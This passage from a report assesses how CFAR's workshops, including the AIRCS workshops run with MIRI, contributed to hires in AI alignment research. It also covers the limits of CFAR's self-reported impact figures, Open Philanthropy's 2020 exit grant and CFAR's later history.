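CFAR's own staff also decided what counted as "high-impact", "substantially better" and "significant", and they published the figures in the same month as a fundraising appeal that relied on them. CFAR did not report having outsiders check these decisions, or testing whether two people reading the same answers would judge them the same way. It kept the 22 profiles private because they contained personal information and the kind of frank judgments that hiring committees make, and it acknowledged that this made its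 analysis harder for others to evaluate. Open Philanthropy may have been better placed than most to evaluate it, since some of the people profiled worked there, but it did not say whether it had consulted them.

CFAR also did not look for people whose careers it had made worse. The survey had no category for decreases in impact, so someone who gave up valuable work because of a workshop would have had no IEI. The 159 is therefore a count of reported gains, with no losses subtracted. CFAR recognized that its interviews had the same gap, because a person it had drawn away from high-impact work would be unlikely to appear on a list of its highest-impact alumni.

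## Hires in alignment research and the end of the funding

In December 2019, near the end of the two-year grant, CFAR published figures on people who had gone into alignment research after its workshops. These figures were more concrete than the 2017 survey because they counted only people who held research positions, not those who were just on a promising path. But CFAR was still assessing its own influence, as it had in the survey.

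### What CFAR could count

CFAR reported that 12 people had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research after attending the AIRCS workshops it ran with MIRI. It believed that AIRCS had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of these cases. MIRI had hired six graduates, and others had gone to the Future of Humanity Institute, the research organization Ought and OpenAI's alignment team.

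Three of the 12 had since left, two from internships and one from a full-time job, and were not working as alignment researchers. CFAR thought some of them might return, and it expected more graduates to enter the field because similar programs had often taken a couple of years to show effects. It did not say whether the three who left were among the nine it had influenced, so between six and nine of those people were still in their positions. CFAR left the details of its estimates for a later document on its 2019 impact data and did not say how large an influence had to be to count as non-trivial.

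Twelve is a small share of the people who attended. At about nine workshops a year with 15 participants each, AIRCS had filled roughly 250 places, some of them with repeat attendees. But at the end of 2017, MIRI had set out to hire only about ten research staff in two years (MIRI 2019). Two years later its research team had grown by eight, with a ninth due to start in February 2020. MIRI typically found its hires through AIRCS. Six AIRCS graduates would be a large part of that growth, although some of them may have been interns or may have left again.

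CFAR also looked at the 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended some kind of workshop. CFAR claimed that workshops had played some causal role in at least 15 careers, which leaves up to 23 attendees whose careers it did not claim to have influenced. Attendance alone is weak evidence of influence, because people who already worked on existential risk also came to workshops, including the one at the Future of Humanity Institute.

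The 15 careers cannot be credited to the 2018 grant, because they could have resulted from any workshop since CFAR began in 2012. Scott Garrabrant, for example, was still at MIRI in 2019 but had attended the summer fellows program in 2015, before Open Philanthropy had given CFAR any money. The 15 also cannot be added to the nine from AIRCS, since some people are probably in both groups.

A third list appeared in a CFAR grant application, part of which the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) published that August. CFAR named the employers of 24 graduates who had later decided to work on AI safety: 16 were at MIRI, three at OpenAI, two at CHAI, and one each at Ought, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. CFAR estimated how much it had affected their decisions only in a confidential section.

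### An applicant's account

Arthur Milchior, a logician who had been a postdoctoral researcher in France, wrote the account of the AIRCS fireside conversation. His review, *AIRCS Workshop*, also gives an outsider's view of how the workshops worked as a hiring process. He writes that he applied to MIRI after one of its researchers, Buck Shlegeris, encouraged software engineers to do so. He took an online quiz, had two interviews and completed a paid two-day programming task. MIRI then invited him to AIRCS because it wanted to meet him before deciding.

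This order of events matters for CFAR's figures. If MIRI had hired Milchior, he would have been an AIRCS graduate with a job in alignment research, even though he applied before anyone invited him to the workshop. CFAR might not have claimed a causal role in his case. But a workshop that is also the last stage of a job application will have hires among its graduates whether or not it changes anyone's plans.

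Milchior found it awkward to be a participant and an applicant at once. The instructors asked participants to practice CFAR's techniques on a personal problem, and one of his biggest problems was that he needed a job. The staff helping him with it might also be asked their opinion of him. He had to fill in a feedback form before he knew whether MIRI wanted him.

He left without knowing what he could concretely do to help with alignment, although finding out had been one of his main goals. He had more success understanding why the staff were so worried. After a class on double crux, he worked out that he was far more pessimistic than most of them about the future of scientific research, and so less inclined to expect very advanced AI. The technique seems to have helped him find the source of the disagreement, but it did not lead him to take up alignment work.

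Shlegeris, Milchior's recruiter, replied that the review had somewhat misinterpreted several remarks. But he confirmed that the workshop had "made the difference" to whether MIRI made an offer at that point. He had guessed beforehand that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to join immediately, and had invited him as a gamble. Salamon replied that recruiting for MIRI was only part of the workshop's purpose. Some participants went on to other organizations, and some realized that AI safety did not suit them, which she also considered a good outcome. Another commenter thought that most participants had a strongly positive experience and that the hiring question had affected Milchior more than usual. MIRI linked to the review and the discussion in its newsletter.

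### Why no cost per researcher follows

Dividing the $1,000,000 grant by the nine people whom AIRCS influenced gives about $111,000 each. Since AIRCS took up only about a third of CFAR's staff time, one could also divide just a third of the grant among them, which gives about $37,000 each, but neither figure is the cost of an additional alignment researcher.

Both calculations leave out MIRI's spending on AIRCS, which was free for participants, and other donors' support for CFAR. In 2018 CFAR spent roughly $1.6 million on things other than its venue. A third of that is more than $500,000, while the lower calculation includes only $333,000 for two years.

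CFAR also did not claim that all nine would have stayed out of the field without AIRCS. Patrick LaVictoire guessed that CFAR had doubled his chance of joining MIRI. If AIRCS likewise doubled each person's chance of entering the field, about half of the nine would have entered anyway, and both figures would double.

Other omissions make the grant look worse than it was. The $111,000 figure counts the whole grant as a cost of AIRCS and leaves out any value from the mainline workshops and other programs the grant helped support. CFAR guessed that about half its impact came from effects other than career changes, such as better reasoning about existential risk, but admitted that its evidence for these effects was harder to assess.

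It is also uncertain how much AIRCS needed Open Philanthropy's money. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote that he expected MIRI to pay for the programmer workshops in any case, but that the workshops relied on CFAR for instructors. If CFAR would have had to let those instructors go without the grant, the grant may have been necessary for most of the hires; otherwise, it may have added few.

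### How much depended on MIRI

MIRI had hired half of the 12 AIRCS graduates and employed two-thirds of the people on CFAR's August list. The value of CFAR's recruiting therefore depended heavily on MIRI's research. CFAR's warning to donors and Open Philanthropy's 2016 doubts about recruiting for MIRI both reflected this dependence.

MIRI was growing mainly to pursue research it had begun in 2017. It wanted to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align, without relying on gradient descent, the process of gradual adjustment that developers use to train neural networks. It kept most of this work private, so outsiders had little chance to judge it. At the end of 2019, Nate Soares reported that progress was slower than he had expected but steady, and that he expected exciting results reasonably soon.

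A year later Soares had changed his mind. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some of the project's staff were leaving MIRI, some were trying to rescue the project, and others were moving to new experiments.

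MIRI's change of course lowers the value of having recruited people for its 2017 program, but the recruits could still do other useful work. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019, spent much of the next year on public research outside that program. He compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI and began mentoring two newcomers to the field. He may not have come through AIRCS, but his work shows that a MIRI researcher could contribute outside the failed program. About half of the AIRCS hires were at other organizations.

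### CFAR's condition in 2019

Open Philanthropy had worried about CFAR's management in 2016, and CFAR said three years later that it was much better run. It had improved its systems for operations, budgets and finances, and its permanent venue made workshops cheaper and quicker to organize. CFAR also thought its staff trusted one another more.

CFAR changed its hiring, admissions and conduct policies after investigating its own mistakes over a decision by a panel it had set up to handle community disputes. It skipped its usual fundraiser in fall 2018 because it did not want to ask the community for money before it had found out what went wrong and released a public statement. Habryka thought this was the right choice and that CFAR had responded well overall. But when CFAR advertised new workshops in 2022, a commenter wrote that evidence of better safeguards "remains scant" and that a general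 statement about reforms was not enough.

Without the fundraiser, CFAR was short of money midway through Open Philanthropy's grant. Habryka thought CFAR might have to lay off much of its staff, and in April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave it $150,000. He praised CFAR's past work in recruiting people and spreading good habits of reasoning, but he doubted that it could keep this up. Many of its founders and early employees had left or reduced their involvement, and he had the impression that the remaining staff did not find the introductory workshops very exciting.

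The work was also exhausting. Staff spent about a third of their workdays at workshops, where they worked nearly all their waking hours. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR, five said burnout was a substantial reason. A former instructor who applied to the fund believed burnout was the reason most former employees had left. By the end of 2019, CFAR had considerably fewer staff than in 2017 and 2018, and they had little time to improve their skills. CFAR was considering a schedule with a month's break after every three months of work.

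CFAR's difficulty in measuring its results was more relevant to Open Philanthropy's test. CFAR wrote that it had "limited ability to track the effects of our workshops". People sometimes told CFAR that a workshop had changed their careers, but neither they nor the staff could predict well what would have happened otherwise. CFAR hoped to hire someone to help Dan Keys collect and analyze data. It also planned an outside advisory board, initially for one year, that would publish reports on CFAR's progress.

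Habryka was less troubled by the lack of clear measures. In August 2019 he contrasted CFAR with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that can show donors how many bed nets it has distributed. He thought a charity that focuses on easily measured results may neglect more valuable work and encourage people to game the measures. He wanted CFAR to be somewhat easier to evaluate, but recommended another $150,000, mainly because he trusted its decisions. A private donor provided the money instead.

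Habryka warned that his evidence for this trust probably would not convince others. He also had close ties to CFAR, which was technically his employer and gave operational support to LessWrong, where he worked. Trust based on years of personal contact may be a sensible basis for a grant, but Open Philanthropy had asked CFAR for evidence.

### The exit grant

In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a final $375,000 in general support. It called this an "exit grant" that would provide about one year of operating support. CFAR had spent roughly four times as much in 2018, excluding the venue, so Open Philanthropy probably meant the money to replace a year of its own funding, not to cover CFAR's whole budget. The grant was a quarter less than the $500,000 a year CFAR had been receiving. Claire Zabel, not Beckstead, investigated it.

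Open Philanthropy gave no reason for ending its support. It repeated its earlier description of CFAR's workshops and their connection with AI risk but did not mention the 2018 test, so the exit grant does not show that CFAR failed the test. Open Philanthropy might have found the evidence inadequate, accepted the evidence but preferred to spend the money elsewhere, or lost confidence in CFAR for other reasons.

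Open Philanthropy's other decisions do not show why it stopped funding CFAR. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky (2019) listed CFAR among Open Philanthropy's major effective altruism grants and announced an experiment with a new way of setting grant sizes for some of the largest recipients in that field, but he did not say how this would affect CFAR. Open Philanthropy may also have had doubts about recruiting for MIRI, but it gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, and MIRI did not announce the failure of its main research program until ten months after CFAR's exit grant. Open Philanthropy also kept some ties with CFAR, funding the SPARC summer program again in 2022.

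### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Seven months after the exit grant, Open Philanthropy began its own survey of what had influenced people's careers. Most of the roughly 200 respondents were involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future and includes much of AI safety. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* placed CFAR in a "second tier" of influences, together with OpenAI and LessWrong. By some measures these three had increased respondents' expected impact as much as the top group, which included 80,000 Hours and the Future of Humanity Institute, and by other measures less.

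This is better evidence than CFAR's own surveys in one important way, because CFAR did not choose the respondents and Open Philanthropy asked them about 34 organizations, publications and other influences. It supports the view that CFAR mattered to many people who went on to longtermist work. Respondents gave negative answers more often about groups associated with the rationality community than about others, though some of those groups still had a fairly high net impact.

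The survey could not show how many people CFAR had moved into alignment research. Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whom it or its advisers knew and considered especially promising, so it learned little about people who had tried this path and left, or had been put off at the start. Rose thought most of the effects the survey recorded had happened between 2015 and 2018. The survey would therefore have missed much of what AIRCS did in 2019, and many of the effects it found would have predated the 2018 grant.

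### CFAR after the funding ended

The pandemic stopped CFAR's in-person workshops soon after the exit grant. In a reply quoted in *How is it going with CFAR?*, CFAR said it was on sabbatical and considering online workshops or mentoring. In 2022 it offered free, experimental workshops in Prague. It then ran no mainline workshops until November 2025, according to CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program*. By then it had changed its name to "A Center for Applied Rationality" to avoid implying it was the only one. It scheduled another workshop near Austin, Texas, for January 2026. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced one in the San Francisco Bay Area for that fall.

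CFAR now employs its instructors only part-time and pays them by the hour. In its appeal to donors at the end of 2025, Salamon wrote that CFAR did not yet have a proven plan for supporting itself. She recalled that a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 had come from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in other ways.

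About 1,900 people had attended a CFAR program of at least four and a half days, and Salamon had come to regret how she had treated some of them. She had been constantly afraid of AI risk and had paid most attention to participants who might do good technical work on it, preferably with a style of thinking like MIRI's, or who might donate or spread CFAR's ideas. She now thought this focus was too narrow and said she could no longer run the old workshops herself.
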